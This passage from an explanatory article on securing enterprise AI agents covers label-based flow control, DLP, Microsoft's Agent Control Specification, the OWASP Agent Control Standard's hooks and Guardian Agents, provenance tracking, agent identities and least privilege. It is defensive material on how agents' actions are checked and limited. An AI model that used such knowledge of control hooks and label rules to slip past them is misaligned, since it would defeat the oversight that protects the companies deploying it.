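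DLP is weaker when agents rewrite content, because they often send a summary instead of the file, and the summary may not carry the file's label. A flow-control system copies the label to everything the agent derives from the file. DLP also usually has no integrity labels, although Microsoft's rule against external emails in Copilot is a crude version of them, since it treats every sender outside the organisation as untrusted.

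A company that has carefully labelled its files for DLP has therefore done much of the work for flow control, but it still has to apply those labels to an agent's actions. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open-source project, defines eight points in an agent's work where software can check a policy, including just before a tool call. A DLP service can detect a card number in a message, and the policy can combine that result with the data's labels, the tool and the recipient.

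In Microsoft's example, an email agent may write only to colleagues, and the policy denies any call to email an outsider, regardless of the message's content. *Building Secure, Enterprise Ready AI Agents with Purview SDK and Agent Framework* (Dhanapathi, 2026) also describes a preview that connects Purview to Microsoft's toolkit for agents.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

OWASP has a separate standard with the same initials, the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to let a company write a control once and use it with agents from different makers. The security company Zenity and other contributors launched it in May 2026, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation.

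The Agent Control Standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent platform pauses for a decision from another program, called a Guardian Agent. At launch, the project listed hooks for events such as receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory and starting another agent. The Guardian Agent can allow, deny or modify the action before it happens. The draft of version 0.1.0 adds the responses "ask" and "defer".

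Suppose the furniture shop uses a refund agent from one company and an email assistant from another. If both support the hooks, one Guardian Agent could enforce the shop's rules on both. The shop would still have to write the rules, because the standard defines only where a check happens and how the two programs communicate.

A product can also support the standard without tracking where data came from. The draft Agent Control Standard requires only a core set of features. Recording the origin of data is an optional feature called ACS-Provenance, and according to the draft, rules like those of FIDES and CaMeL require it. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise conformance for a product that can't run the price list rule above. A buyer who wants that rule should ask for ACS-Provenance by name.

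Adoption of the standard is uncertain. Forkast lists parallel efforts by NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation, and notes that they are not formally coordinated with the standard or each other. Zenity sells agent security, so it benefits if platforms add the hooks, but the standard is open source and competitors can use the same hooks.

### Agent identities and what vendors sell

An agent that uses an employee's login has all of that employee's access, which makes least privilege difficult to enforce. The logs also can't show whether the agent or the employee opened a file. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises guidance from several governments' cybersecurity agencies, which advise companies to treat agents as distinct users and start them on low-risk tasks.

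Security vendors now sell tools for this. Microsoft's Agent 365 lets developers apply the company's identity controls and data security policies to their own agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends keeping an inventory of agents, with their permissions and data access, to find those with more access than they need. It also promotes the vendor's Prisma AIRS as a way to put such advice into practice. The Agent Control Standard project is working on short-lived credentials, which could give an agent access to one order for only a few minutes.

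A central security team can run such tools for the whole company, which is an advantage over leaving permissions to each developer. But a tool can only report that the refund agent has access to the customer list, and someone who knows the agent's job has to decide whether it needs that access.

### Cost, lost function and other companies' software

Building protections into every application takes a lot of work. To add labels to existing tools with Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to define each tool's output format, write a function that assigns labels, and choose or write a policy. Quarantined models add further calls and delay. Someone also has to maintain all this, because Microsoft's toolkit treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public.

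A company can start with the few tools that send data, spend money or change records. Microsoft advises against the extra work for agents with no privileged tools, because the worst they can do is give a wrong answer.

A more serious objection is that these protections can stop an agent from completing its tasks. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs struggling with this trade-off, and few managers would accept an agent that fails half its tasks. However, the system can ask an employee to approve a blocked action, so the task doesn't have to fail. The unprotected agent in the FIDES tests also isn't a fair comparison for a company that would never let it work alone. If that company would otherwise have an employee approve every action, an agent that asks only when a label rule applies may save a good deal of time.

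Protection is hardest when the customer can't redesign the software. A customer can't split Copilot into a planning model and a reading model, or check how a supplier's chatbot combines data. It can still decide which mailboxes and folders to connect, remove permissions employees no longer need, label its files and turn on the rules the maker provides. If the product has hooks, the customer can also check actions from outside.

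Some products offer none of these protections, and then a filter at the boundary may be the only technical control the customer can add. That is a good reason to buy one, but the filter doesn't make the product safe to connect to everything. The shop may have to deny the product access to the customer list until the maker offers better controls.
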